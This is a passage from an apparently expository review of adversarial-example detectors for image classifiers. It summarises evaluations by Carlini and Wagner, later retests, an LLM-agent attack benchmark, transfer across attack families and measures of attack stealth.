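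Three of the ten detectors, those of Grosse, Gong, Metzen and their colleagues, are trained on attack images. Most of the others apply statistical tests or check whether the classifier's answer stays the same under blurring or added randomness. Carlini and Wagner used their own L2 attack throughout and always aimed for a particular wrong label, which is harder than getting any wrong label. When an attack succeeded, they measured how far the altered image was from the original. A detector that attackers can get past can still be useful if it forces them to make changes large enough for a person to notice.

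They had to rebuild most of the detectors because seven of the ten had no public code. Some of the rebuilt versions may be weaker than the originals.

### Attackers who do not know about the detector

The rebuilt detectors matched their published results on simple attacks. The Grosse and Gong detectors caught nearly all gradient-sign and JSMA images, and Metzen's caught 99%. Carlini and Wagner then switched to their stronger attack, and they trained the Grosse and Gong detectors on images made with it.

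| Detector | Data set | Result on the C&W attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 98.5% of attack images flagged |
| Gong and colleagues | MNIST | 98% accuracy |
| Grosse and Gong designs | CIFAR-10 | 70% true positive rate at a 40% false positive rate |
| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 81% true positive rate at a 28% false positive rate |

The supporters' case holds up on MNIST against this kind of attacker. The Grosse detector missed 1.5% of the attack images, and the classifier still labeled half of those correctly, so fewer than 1 in 100 attacks caused an undetected error.

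Detection was much worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, probably because the attack can succeed with much smaller changes to CIFAR-10 images. Against an undefended classifier, the average L2 distance between the original and altered images was 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, that is about 19 steps out of 255 per pixel on MNIST and less than 1 step on CIFAR-10. Gong and colleagues had reported nearly perfect detection on CIFAR-10, but for gradient-sign changes of almost 8 steps per pixel.

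MNIST also makes detection easier because the borders of its images are almost always pure black, and attacks tend to brighten them slightly. Carlini and Wagner found that this explained the success of one of the statistical schemes on MNIST, and that the same scheme failed completely on CIFAR-10. A trained detector could also learn to rely on brightened borders, which would be useless on photographs.

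The figure for Metzen's detector is less certain than the others because Carlini and Wagner found the detector very hard to train. They tried several training methods and settings and reported the best version they obtained. More training effort might bring the false positive rate below 28%. Even so, the drop from 99% suggests that tests using only simple attacks can overstate how well a detector works.

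### Classifier and detector as a single network

A fully informed attacker needs an image that fools both networks. Carlini and Wagner reduced this to a problem that they had already solved. Suppose the target classifier has N classes with logits Z_F(x)₁ to Z_F(x)_N, and the detector outputs one number, Z_D(x), which is positive when it flags the image. They defined a combined classifier G with N + 1 scores:

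G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N,  and  G(x)_N+1 = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

The extra score represents the class "attack". As long as the largest logit is positive, the extra score is the highest when Z_D is above zero. When Z_D is below zero, the classifier's usual label has the highest score.

For example, suppose an altered picture of a cat gives logits of 4 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", and the detector outputs 0.5. The extra score is (0.5 + 1) × 4 = 6, which is higher than both logits, so the combined answer is "attack". If further changes bring the logits to 3 and 4 and the detector's output to −0.25, the extra score is (−0.25 + 1) × 4 = 3. The combined answer is then "dog", so the image has the wrong label and has passed the detector.

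An attacker who can make G output "dog" has therefore fooled both networks at once. G is a classifier with one extra class, so the C&W attack, which finds small changes that move an image from one class to another, can be used on it. Grosse's detector already had this form, so Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly.

The attack needs gradients that show how each pixel affects the detector's output, and a neural network detector normally provides them. Adding such a detector therefore gives the attacker another class boundary to cross, and adversarial images already cross boundaries of this kind easily.

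| Detector | Data set | Average distance without detector | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Gong and colleagues | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |

The attack succeeded every time against the Grosse and Gong detectors. On CIFAR-10, they increased the distance between the original and altered pictures by less than 5%. Metzen's detector caused the largest percentage increase, but the resulting distance of 0.227 is still only about 1 step on the 0–255 scale per pixel value, and people could not tell the altered pictures from the originals.

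A simplified calculation shows why an attacker can evade a detector with little extra change to the picture. Suppose that both networks are roughly linear near a given picture. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the direction of change that leads most quickly to the wrong label and the direction that raises the detector's output most quickly, so that ρ is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. An attacker who wants the wrong label without raising the detector's output at all must make a change 1/√(1 − ρ²) times as large as an attacker who ignores the detector.

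| Overlap between the two directions (ρ) | Size of change needed, relative to no detector |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 |

In this model, the 10% increase for Grosse's detector corresponds to an overlap of about 0.4, and the 34% for Metzen's to about 0.67. Real networks aren't linear, so these values are only a rough guide, but they show how a detector can be very accurate against standard attacks and still be easy to evade. A modest overlap is enough to catch an attacker who ignores the detector, because the small signals from thousands of pixels add up. To be hard to evade, the detector would have to respond to almost exactly the changes that fool the classifier.

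Carlini and Wagner concluded that trained detectors were the least effective of the schemes they studied. The most resistant scheme used no second network, but ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off, a technique called dropout, and flagged images for which its answers varied. Their first attack on the combined classifier and detector failed because the detector still caught 60% of the images. After they changed what the attack minimised, 98% of the images evaded detection on MNIST, at an average distance of 3.68 from the originals. On CIFAR-10 the distance rose about fivefold, though the changes remained invisible.

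Carlini and Wagner's failed first attempt matters for reading other papers because, if they had stopped there, they would have reported a detector that withstood a fully informed attacker. Gong and colleagues stopped at a similar point, after testing their own detector with a second gradient-sign attack and finding that it still flagged everything.

### Attackers who work from an imitation

The test with a partly informed attacker is closer to a hosted service's situation. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half. They trained the defender's network on one half and the attacker's imitation on the other, and both networks had Grosse's extra class. They then built attack images against the imitation and tried them on the defender's network.

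The attack succeeded 98% of the time at an average distance of 5.3, compared with 98% at a distance of 5.1 without any detection. Gong's detector gave identical results. Hiding the detector's weights therefore made almost no difference.

Hiding the classifier helped, because images built on an imitation needed more than twice the distance of images built on the real network. Carlini and Wagner say elsewhere in the study that people begin to notice the alteration on MNIST at a distance of about 3.81. At 5.3, many of these digits would probably look tampered with. A person reviewing the images might catch them, but this protection existed before anyone added a detector.

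In a similar test, Grosse and colleagues used JSMA, and only about 6.7% of attacks produced the wrong digit. The C&W attack can push an image well past the class boundary, which makes it more likely to fool a network the attacker has never seen. The result depends so much on the attack that the difference between 6.7% and 98% is a good reason to be careful with any claim that secrecy protects a detector.

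In the attack on Metzen's design, the attacker had access to the real target classifier but only an imitation of the detector. Images that barely fooled the imitation also fooled the real detector 84% of the time. Altering the images more raised this to 98% and increased their distance from the originals by another 28%. Carlini and Wagner give these figures for MNIST but describe the detector as one for CIFAR-10, so "MNIST" is probably a slip.

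These attackers knew the detector's design and training method, and had as much data as the defender, from the same source. A detector trained on private photographs, with a design that was never published, would be harder to imitate, but the study did not measure how much harder.

### What a hosted service can keep hidden

Some defenders reply that attackers in these experiments know far more than a real customer could. An attacker who holds a company's weights has already stolen them or works there, which is a larger security failure with its own remedies. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that researchers judge defences too harshly and attacks too leniently. They also object that the usual tests evaluate the model in isolation, when in practice it is one part of a system with logs, account limits and staff who can respond.

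They support this with four documented attacks on deployed systems or security tests of them. At Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, a badly configured server exposed source code and credentials that would have let an outsider download model information. In the other three cases, the attackers could send as many inputs as they liked. Researchers found that Proofpoint, an email security company, was attaching its spam model's outputs to message headers. They collected these outputs, trained a stand-in model on them, and used it to design emails that evaded the real filter. Kaspersky's researchers used much the same method against their own company's malware detector, which gave only a yes-or-no answer. In the fourth case, fraudsters in China fed deepfake images directly into a facial recognition app.

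Eykholt and colleagues conclude that attackers must first probe a system to learn about it, and that a provider can notice and interrupt the probing. They also cite a study of a deployed phishing-page detector. The study found small traces of evasion attempts, all of which relied on simple tricks such as blurring, cropping and misspelling rather than a published attack algorithm.

This reply is strong against the results from fully informed attackers, because a service that returns only a label, and never the detector's output, gives the attacker no gradients for either network. The 100% success rates against the Grosse and Gong detectors show that the pattern can be removed, but they don't measure how often a customer who sees only labels could remove it.

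The reply is weaker against an attacker who has an imitation of the model, because they may need to send the real service only the finished image. Eykholt and colleagues accept that monitoring cannot help when the attacker has already prepared an adversarial input. The Proofpoint and Kaspersky cases show that imitations can work against commercial models whose weights are secret, though neither case involved an image classifier protected by a detector.

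Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing rule in security engineering, a defence should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A detector's weights are the nearest thing it has to a key, but the experiment with split training data suggests that they make a poor one. Two detectors trained in the same way on similar data often make the same mistakes, so an attacker may be able to use another detector's weights in place of the secret ones.

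### Later re-evaluations

Later studies mostly agree with Carlini and Wagner. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, from the same year (2017), is a partial exception. It describes a detector that cleans the image and flags it if the classifier's label changes. In the paper's own test on 1,000 MNIST digits, a detector-aware C&W attack succeeded on 67.37%, compared with nearly 100% against most earlier schemes. Most of the attacks still worked, however, and the test covers only MNIST. The figure is also a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, since a better attack might succeed on more of the digits.

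The next case shows how much a better attack can change. A paper at ICML 2019, a leading machine learning conference, proposed adding random noise to an image and checking how the logits move. It reported a true positive rate of 99% at a false positive rate of 1% on CIFAR-10. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, first improved the scheme by replacing its fixed statistical test with a small trained network. They then built attack images whose logits, with and without noise, resembled those of ordinary images. They allowed changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 and set the false positive rate at 5%:

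| Attack | Statistical test, true positive rate | Trained detector, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard C&W objective | 99.9% | 100% |
| Detector-aware attack suggested by the scheme's inventors | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Detector-aware attack of Hosseini and colleagues | 2.2% | 1.6% |

These results are for one noise level. At the other three, both detectors caught less than 1% of the last kind of attack.

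An attacker could make the trained detector flag only 1.6% of attack images, compared with 5% of ordinary ones. Testing only the attack its inventors suggested would have made the detector look robust, because it scored 93.5% against that attack. Pu and colleagues' newer detector also relies on the response to added noise, so it may have the same weakness. A provider could add the new attack images to the training data, a countermeasure that researchers have tested separately.

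*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) retested four detectors from leading conferences between 2019 and 2021 that nobody had yet broken. An attack succeeded if the image received the chosen wrong label and passed the detector. The detectors had a false positive rate of 5%, and the attacks changed pixel values by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 steps out of 255.

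| Detector | How it works | Success rate in the original paper | Success rate on retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Plants weaknesses in the classifier that attacks tend to exploit, then looks for signs of them | 2% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | A trained network reads the classifier's inner activity | At most 13% | 83% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Compares the classifier with a second version that sees a transformed image | At most 9% | 93% |
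| Steganalysis | A trained detector reads statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 98.8% |

With changes of up to 8 steps, every attack succeeded against all four detectors. Even when Bryniarski and colleagues set the thresholds so that the detectors flagged half of all ordinary images, between 62% and 98% of these larger attacks succeeded. The attacks on CIFAR-10 took a few minutes on one graphics processor, and those on ImageNet took a few hours. The inventors of the first two detectors checked the attack images and confirmed that they worked.

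All of these attackers were fully informed, so the defenders' reply about hosted services applies here too. The original steganalysis detector also combined many simple classifiers in a way that gives no useful gradients, and Bryniarski and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network that used the same pixel statistics. Their result shows that an attacker can imitate those statistics, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker could evade the original detector.

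Two of the four older detectors closely resemble newer ones. NeuroTrace, like Dense Layer Analysis, looks for attacks in the classifier's internal activity. Most of the 51 measurements in FeatureLens describe changes between neighbouring pixels, as the steganalysis statistics do. High accuracy on standard attacks was also the main evidence for the older detectors before someone targeted them, so it cannot show whether the newer ones would hold up better against an attacker who targets them.

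### AI agents that attack published defences

Retesting a defence used to require an expert who could read its code and adapt an attack to it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this work language models could do alone. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations of image defences from 46 research papers, including several detectors, and 24 defences from a Google teaching course, with code written to be easy to follow. An AI agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images and had to write an attack. The attack succeeded if it cut the defended classifier's accuracy to less than half of its normal value.

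In the first version of the study, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best single model on research code, breaking 11 of the 51 defences (21%). In the conference version a few months later, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% and several agents combined broke 37%. The combined agents broke 87% of the teaching examples. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what an agent can do at the end of 2026.

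The agents easily defeated some of the detectors. Five of the six reduced the classifier's accuracy with BAARD, a detector from 2023, from its normal 94.1% to zero. With MagNet, from 2017, accuracy fell from 71.1% to about 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have run some defences with poor settings, so one successful attack in the benchmark does not prove that a defence is broken in its best form.

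The agents' failures are even weaker evidence that a defence works. No agent broke the honeypot detector, which Bryniarski and colleagues had evaded almost every time four years earlier. Many failures had nothing to do with security. No model succeeded against any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients from only 22.

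The cost was between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. These agents had the source code, which a customer of a hosted service does not have. But a provider that installs a published detector has to assume that attackers can download the same code, train their own copy and have an agent practise attacking it for a few dollars. The provider can also test the detector this way before deploying it.

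## Whether a detector catches attacks it was not trained on, and stealthy ones

An attacker can get past a detector without knowing that it exists, and may only need to use an attack family that the provider left out of the training data. The 2017 detectors had mixed results on such attacks, and those trained on gradient-sign attacks did badly on JSMA. More detailed tests show when detection carries over to a new attack and how much accuracy drops.

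### From one attack family to another

Metzen and colleagues trained five detectors on pictures from their ten ImageNet classes, one for each of five attacks, and tested every detector on all five. The test set had 500 pictures and an attack version of each. Each column below gives the accuracy of one detector, and guessing would give 0.5:

| Tested on | Trained on one-step L∞ | Trained on iterated L∞ | Trained on iterated L2 | Trained on DeepFool L2 | Trained on DeepFool L∞ |
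|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step L∞ | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Iterated L∞ | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Iterated L2 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| DeepFool L2 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| DeepFool L∞ | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The detector trained on the one-step gradient-sign attack scored 0.89 on that attack and 0.84 on its iterated version. Its score fell to 0.66 on the iterated L2 attack and 0.61 on L2 DeepFool.

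These accuracies understate the loss in detection. On a half-and-half test set, accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. The detector makes the same mistakes on ordinary pictures whichever attack it faces, so the fall from 0.89 to 0.61 comes entirely from the true positive rate, which must have dropped by 2 × 0.28, or 56 percentage points. For the one-step attack, the two rates add up to 1.78 and neither can exceed 1, so the detector caught at least 78% of those attacks. With the 56-point drop, it caught only between 22% and 44% of the L2 DeepFool attacks.

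The two detectors trained on DeepFool did much better, averaging 0.87 (L∞) and 0.84 (L2) over the four attacks each had not seen, compared with 0.73 for the detector trained on the one-step attack. Metzen and colleagues concluded that detection carries over best between similar attacks, and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. They call an attack strong if it often fools the target classifier and is hard to detect.

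A likely reason is that a detector trained on a weak attack has too easy a task. The one-step attack changes every pixel by the full perturbation size, and a detector can do well by learning that crude pattern alone. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so a detector trained on it has to learn a fainter pattern, which cruder attacks probably contain as well.

The rule has exceptions. The iterated L2 attack is stronger than the one-step attack, yet the detector trained on it scored only 0.63 on one-step images. On CIFAR-10, the DeepFool detectors did poorly on other attacks, while detectors trained on the iterated attacks did fairly well on DeepFool, the reverse of the ImageNet result. This may be because Metzen and colleagues attached the CIFAR-10 DeepFool detectors to a later layer than the others. A provider can't assume that a detector trained on one strong attack will catch the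 others without testing it on its own classifier.

### Why detectors carry over from small changes to large ones

Detectors usually catch changes larger than those they trained on but often miss smaller ones. Much of this difference could come from where training sets the threshold.

The simplified detector described earlier, which adds up small prediction errors across an image, shows how. Suppose it guesses 75% of the attack's directions correctly. An attack of size 1 then shifts the total by 2.8 times its usual spread, and an attack of size 4 shifts it by 11.1 times. If training puts the threshold halfway between the ordinary images and the attack images, the results are:

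| Trained on | Threshold, in spreads | False positive rate | True positive rate, size 1 | True positive rate, size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 1 | 1.4 | 8.3% | 91.7% | Nearly 100% |
| Size 4 | 5.5 | Nearly 0% | 0.3% | Nearly 100% |

Training a detector on small changes causes some false alarms, but the detector catches attacks that use either small or large changes. A detector trained on large changes looks perfect when tested on large changes but misses almost every attack that uses small ones, much as Gong and colleagues' detector did.

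Both versions rank images in the same order, so on size 1 both have an AUC of 0.975. The provider could repair the bad one by lowering its threshold. Yang and colleagues saw a failure of this kind when they tested FeatureLens on DAmageNet. Moving the threshold does not help if the new attack changes things that the detector never learned to measure. Metzen and colleagues reported only accuracies for their transfer tests, so their table doesn't show which kind of failure occurred.

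### Giving the detector less detail

In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) tried to improve transfer to new attacks by giving the detector less detail. They reduced the output of each neuron in a late layer of the target classifier to a coarse code, either on or off, or one of four levels. The detector compares the resulting pattern with stored patterns from ordinary and attack images. Lu and colleagues expected attacks of all kinds to produce unusual combinations of active neurons, and thought that exact values would only make the detector fit quirks of the training attack.

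The detector was trained on one L∞ attack and tested on others. On CIFAR-10, it generalized better to the other attacks than a detector of Metzen's design, although the two were about equally good when the training and test attacks matched. On ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, it lost relatively little accuracy on the other attacks. These comparisons were published only as plots, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

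They gave figures for a related test. In it, the target classifier judges whether a photograph and its depth map, which records how far each point is from the camera, show a real scene. Lu and colleagues left five kinds of non-genuine picture out of the training data and counted how many of those the classifier accepted as real the detector then rejected:

| Kind of picture | Number tested | Accepted by the classifier | Rejected by the detector, of those accepted | Passed both |
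|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank depth map | 1,449 | 23.5% | 82.0% | 4.2% |
| Shrunk and enlarged again | 1,449 | 24.8% | 87.6% | 3.1% |
| Heavily compressed | 1,449 | 63.6% | 81.8% | 11.6% |
| From the Sintel collection | 54 | 72.4% | 61.4% | 27.9% |
| From the Middlebury collection | 30 | 76.0% | 47.8% | 39.7% |

The detector also rejected 10.8% of the genuine pictures that the classifier had accepted. It therefore rejected unfamiliar images at well above its false positive rate, but unevenly. Because these pictures were not adversarial, the test shows that coarse codes can detect unfamiliar images but does not show that they catch new attack algorithms.

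Lu and colleagues also noticed that the DeepFool attacks, which were the hardest to detect, stop so early that the classifier gives the wrong label with little confidence. A provider can check for this by dividing the second-highest score by the highest. If the scores are 60% for "dog" and 15% for "cat", the ratio is 0.25. On CIFAR-10, rejecting every image with a ratio above 0.25 blocked 63% of the images from a version of DeepFool built to fool the detector too, and 7% of ordinary images. With a limit of 0.5 on ImageNet, the figures were 96% and 11%.

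An attacker can avoid this check by pushing the image further past the class boundary. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, doing so made the activity inside the classifier more abnormal and so easier to detect. Using both checks therefore makes evasion harder, but it also causes more false alarms.

### Response profiles in vision-language models

Vashagh and Razavi-Far reported a larger and more recent transfer test in October 2026, using their detector for vision-language models. Their target classifier compares a picture with captions such as "a photo of a ship" and picks the closest caption. Their detector compares the same picture with 70 other captions about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants.

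The detector reduces these 70 similarities to 43 measurements. Twenty-eight are simple statistics, four for each of the seven categories. The others include whether related captions get similar responses, how far the responses are from those of ordinary pictures, and how much they change when the picture is shifted or blurred slightly or its contrast is adjusted. Apart from the simple statistics, this last group added the most to the detector's accuracy.

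Vashagh and Razavi-Far used three sets of small pictures (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet), three vision-language models and five attacks. Besides PGD and C&W, the attacks were:

- MI-FGSM, an iterated gradient-sign attack in which each step carries on part of the movement of the steps before it.
- AutoAttack, a standard bundle of several attacks.
- Flow, which warps the picture slightly instead of changing its pixel values directly.

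They first trained a separate detector for every combination, 45 in all. They then took the nine detectors trained on PGD and tested them on the other four attacks. The averages below are over the nine combinations of data set and model:

| Attack | AUC, detector trained on this attack | Lowest of nine | AUC, detector trained on PGD | Lowest of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.981 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.904 |
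| MI-FGSM | 0.978 | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.924 |
| Flow | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.928 | 0.901 |
| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.910 | 0.968 | 0.922 |

Detection carried over well to attacks the detector was not trained on. Across all four attacks, the average AUC was 0.985 when the detector was trained on the same attack it was tested on, and 0.948 when it was trained only on PGD. AUC fell most on Flow, the attack least like PGD, which fits the pattern that Metzen and colleagues found. Flow warps pictures, but even a detector trained only on added noise ranked warped pictures above ordinary ones more than 90% of the time.

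Even this small fall in AUC could let many more attacks through in deployment. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give true positive rates for several cut-down versions of their detector in one setting, PGD on CIFAR-10. The full version had an AUC of 0.987 and caught 93% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. A version with an AUC of 0.947, almost the same as the transfer average, caught 74% at the same false positive rate. If the same relation holds for unfamiliar attacks, the share missed would rise from about 7% to about 26%.

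Of the three data sets, STL-10 gives better evidence than Tiny-ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, with one of the three models, the classifier's own top score separated attacks from ordinary pictures with an AUC of at least 0.994 for every attack, so those attacks hardly required a trained detector. AutoAttack on Tiny-ImageNet also ran in a simplified mode of 20 repeated steps, which is close to PGD. On STL-10, the top score alone had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.91 on the four unfamiliar attacks, while the PGD-trained detectors had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.99.

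The experiments measured transfer only from PGD, a strong attack, to other attacks. A detector trained on Flow or on a one-step attack might detect other attacks much less well. The detector also takes its input from the same model that the attacker targeted. A provider whose classifier is an ordinary neural network would have to run a vision-language model alongside it, and an attack on the classifier might disturb the vision-language model less than a direct attack would.

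### A detector that never trains on attacks

Krakover, Levi and colleagues tested almost that arrangement in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (June 2026). They use CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, only to compare each incoming image with ten captions that describe tampering, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". A separate model classifies the images. If CLIP encodes attacked images much as it encodes noisy ones, their similarity to the captions should rise, whichever classifier the attack targets.

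The provider needs only 200 ordinary pictures. They supply the mean mⱼ and standard deviation dⱼ of the similarity to each caption j. They also supply a weight vⱼ for each caption, which comes from the combination of captions along which ordinary pictures vary most (the first principal component). For a new image with similarities uⱼ, the score is

s = Σⱼ vⱼ · (uⱼ − mⱼ) / dⱼ

Krakover and colleagues ran seven attacks against four target classifiers. For comparison, they also used a simple wavelet method that estimates how much fine-grained noise a picture contains:

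| Attack | AUC of the CLIP score, average of four classifiers | Lowest of four | AUC of the wavelet noise estimate, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient sign | 0.968 | 0.938 | 0.973 |
| Iterated gradient sign | 0.942 | 0.832 | 0.814 |
| PGD | 0.978 | 0.954 | 0.943 |
| AutoAttack | 0.982 | 0.968 | 0.942 |
| Square Attack | 0.963 | 0.936 | 0.670 |
| C&W | 0.761 | 0.628 | 0.506 |
| DeepFool | 0.763 | 0.635 | 0.502 |

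CLIP could detect five of the seven attacks without any attack examples. The wavelet estimate did just as well on the one-step attack, so detecting that attack takes little more than measuring noise. CLIP's advantage over the wavelet estimate was much clearer on Square Attack.

C&W and DeepFool were far harder to detect. Krakover and colleagues attribute this to the changes these attacks make, which tend to follow the edges of objects in the picture, whereas most attacks add something that resembles random noise. They measured how closely the edges in each alteration matched the edges in the original picture, and the match was closer for these two attacks.

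The size of the perturbations may also explain the difficulty. The other five attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, while C&W and DeepFool search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Krakover and colleagues found that larger perturbations move an image further in CLIP's internal space. Their experiment did not hold size constant, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from the edges.

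Perturbation size may also partly explain the contrast with Vashagh and Razavi-Far's result on C&W, an AUC of 0.945 without C&W training. They set the attack's margin κ to 10, which pushes images well past the class boundary. Attacks labelled "C&W" in results tables can therefore differ considerably in how hard they are to detect.

The method also depends partly on attack examples. Krakover and colleagues chose the captions by hand, according to how well they worked on a validation set. The wording mattered, since "A noisy image" was useless while "An image with noise" worked. They also used attack images to choose how to combine the ten similarities. For one of the four classifiers, the figures used to make that choice are identical to the final results, so those results do not come from a separate test.

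Ben Hmida and Khan's comparison with an older detector shows that transfer can fail badly. The older detector measures how far the target classifier's internal activity is from what is typical of each class. On one classifier, ResNet34, it had an AUC of 0.92 against PGD when they tuned it for that attack. A single version for all attacks scored 0.13, so it usually rated ordinary pictures as more suspicious than the attacks. On another, ConvNeXt, the same change hardly affected its score against PGD. NeuroTrace, which also uses internal activity, transferred much better, though they tested it on very few images.

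Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, look for a guarantee that does not depend on the attack. They round every pixel value up or down to a neighbouring prime, using a secret bit for each pixel to choose the direction. With two decimal places, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. They then find the picture's nearest neighbours among ordinary pictures twice, once using the target classifier's inner activity and once using the rounded pixels. An attack moves the picture towards the wrong class in the classifier's activity, but the neighbours found from the rounded pixels tend to stay much the same. A small classifier judges the mismatch from six measurements.

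Kaul and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the classifier and the images, that attacks create a gap between the two views. The gap depends on the strength of the perturbation, so the guarantee is weakest for very small changes, which are also the hardest for trained detectors to catch. The proof covers only the half of the measurements that use close neighbours. The other half compare the picture with the centres of large groups of pictures, and Kaul and colleagues leave the theory for those to later work.

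### Three kinds of stealth

An attack can be stealthy in three senses. It is stealthy to a detector if the features the detector measures look the same as those of ordinary images. It is stealthy to a query monitor if the attacker sends few queries, or queries that don't resemble one another. It is stealthy to a person if the picture looks untouched. An attack can be stealthy in one sense but not another, and papers that call an attack "stealthy" often report tests of only one.

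Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, measured all three for four attacks that use only the scores a service returns. Three of the attacks already existed: Square Attack, SimBA, and SimBA-DCT, the version of SimBA that adds wave patterns. The fourth was their own, ECLIPSE, which uses the scores to build an alteration that blends into the picture and survives image compression. Each attack tried to make a single target classifier label pictures of cats as "dog".

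For the detector test, they used 150 attack images per attack and allowed changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 steps out of 255. They described each image by its frequency spectrum, the amounts of coarse and fine wave patterns it contains. They then trained a separate detector for each attack, so every detector had seen examples of the attack it would face:

| Attack | Accuracy | Precision | True positive rate | AUC |
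|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99% | 0.99 | 91% | 0.96 |
| SimBA-DCT | 93% | 1.00 | 47% | 0.73 |
| SimBA | 90% | 0.80 | 26% | 0.63 |
| ECLIPSE | 87% | 0.03 | 1% | 0.50 |

Square Attack begins with a noise pattern that leaves strong high-frequency traces, and SimBA-DCT leaves a visible block in the low frequencies. ECLIPSE left no trace that this detector could use, even though the detector had trained on ECLIPSE images.

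### How a detector can fail on its own training attack

Training can only find differences that the features contain. Let a(f) be how common a set of feature values f is among attack images, o(f) how common it is among ordinary images, and p the share of attacks in the data. The probability that an image with features f is an attack is

P(attack | f) = p · a(f) / ( p · a(f) + (1 − p) · o(f) )

If a(f) and o(f) are equal everywhere, this is p for every image. More examples or a larger network would not help, because the features contain no information about which kind of image produced them. A different set of features might still separate the two kinds.

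The formula also explains how ECLIPSE's detector could be 87% accurate with an AUC of 0.50. Panebianco and colleagues do not state how many ordinary images they used, but the figures in all four rows fit about 1,000 ordinary images to 150 attack images. A detector that flags nothing would then be right on 1,000 of 1,150 images, or 87%. The SimBA-DCT row fits the same ratio, since catching 47% of 150 attacks with no false alarms gives about 1,070 correct answers out of 1,150, or 93%, as in the table.

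The AUCs were probably calculated from the detector's yes-or-no answers instead of its graded scores. Calculating an AUC this way gives the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, and in all four rows the AUC is within 0.01 of that average. For SimBA, for example, the average is (0.26 + 0.99) / 2, or about 0.63. Each AUC would then describe the detector at a single threshold, and an AUC of 0.50 would be weaker evidence than usual that the detector is guessing.

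That threshold is probably a poor choice when attacks are rare in the training data. With 1,000 ordinary images to 150 attacks, P(attack | f) passes one half only where the features are at least 6.7 times as common among attack images as among ordinary ones. If the graded scores for both kinds of image follow bell curves of equal width, half a standard deviation apart, their true AUC is 0.64, so the scores contain some information. But a detector that maximises accuracy would flag only about 1 attack in 5,000, and an AUC calculated from its yes-or-no answers would be 0.50. ECLIPSE was clearly hard for this detector, but the result does not show that its frequency spectrum is indistinguishable from that of ordinary images.

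### How far the ECLIPSE result reaches

With 150 attack images, the results varied considerably between repeated splits of the data. For SimBA, the true positive rate was 26% ± 23 percentage points and the AUC was 0.63 ± 0.12. The difference between SimBA and SimBA-DCT could easily be due to chance, but the difference between Square Attack and ECLIPSE is too large to be explained by chance.

SimBA was also hard to detect, although its inventors designed it to be simple and to use few queries, not to avoid detectors. This suggests that part of the problem was a weak detector. Panebianco and colleagues tried only frequency spectra as features. They did not use the target classifier's internal activations, which an attack has to disturb to change the label. The detectors of Metzen, Lu and their colleagues do use them, and might do better or worse against ECLIPSE.

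Some evidence suggests that the design of ECLIPSE matters too. When Panebianco and colleagues removed its two new components one at a time, the detector's AUC rose to 0.68 and 0.71. Those values are again uncertain, by 0.09 and 0.14, but the AUC rose both times. The results probably mean that an attacker can shape an alteration to avoid a given kind of feature without access to the detector, so a provider should not depend on only one kind.

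The same study shows how the senses of stealth come apart. Panebianco and colleagues asked 127 people to rate how altered each picture looked, from 0 for not altered to 3 for very visibly altered. They also compressed the attack images as JPEG files, as many websites do with uploads, and recorded how many lost less than 0.3 of the classifier's confidence in the wrong label:

| Attack | AUC of the detector | Ratings of 0 or 1 from people | Little affected by compression |
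|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.96 | 9% | 27% |
| SimBA-DCT | 0.73 | 82% | 5% |
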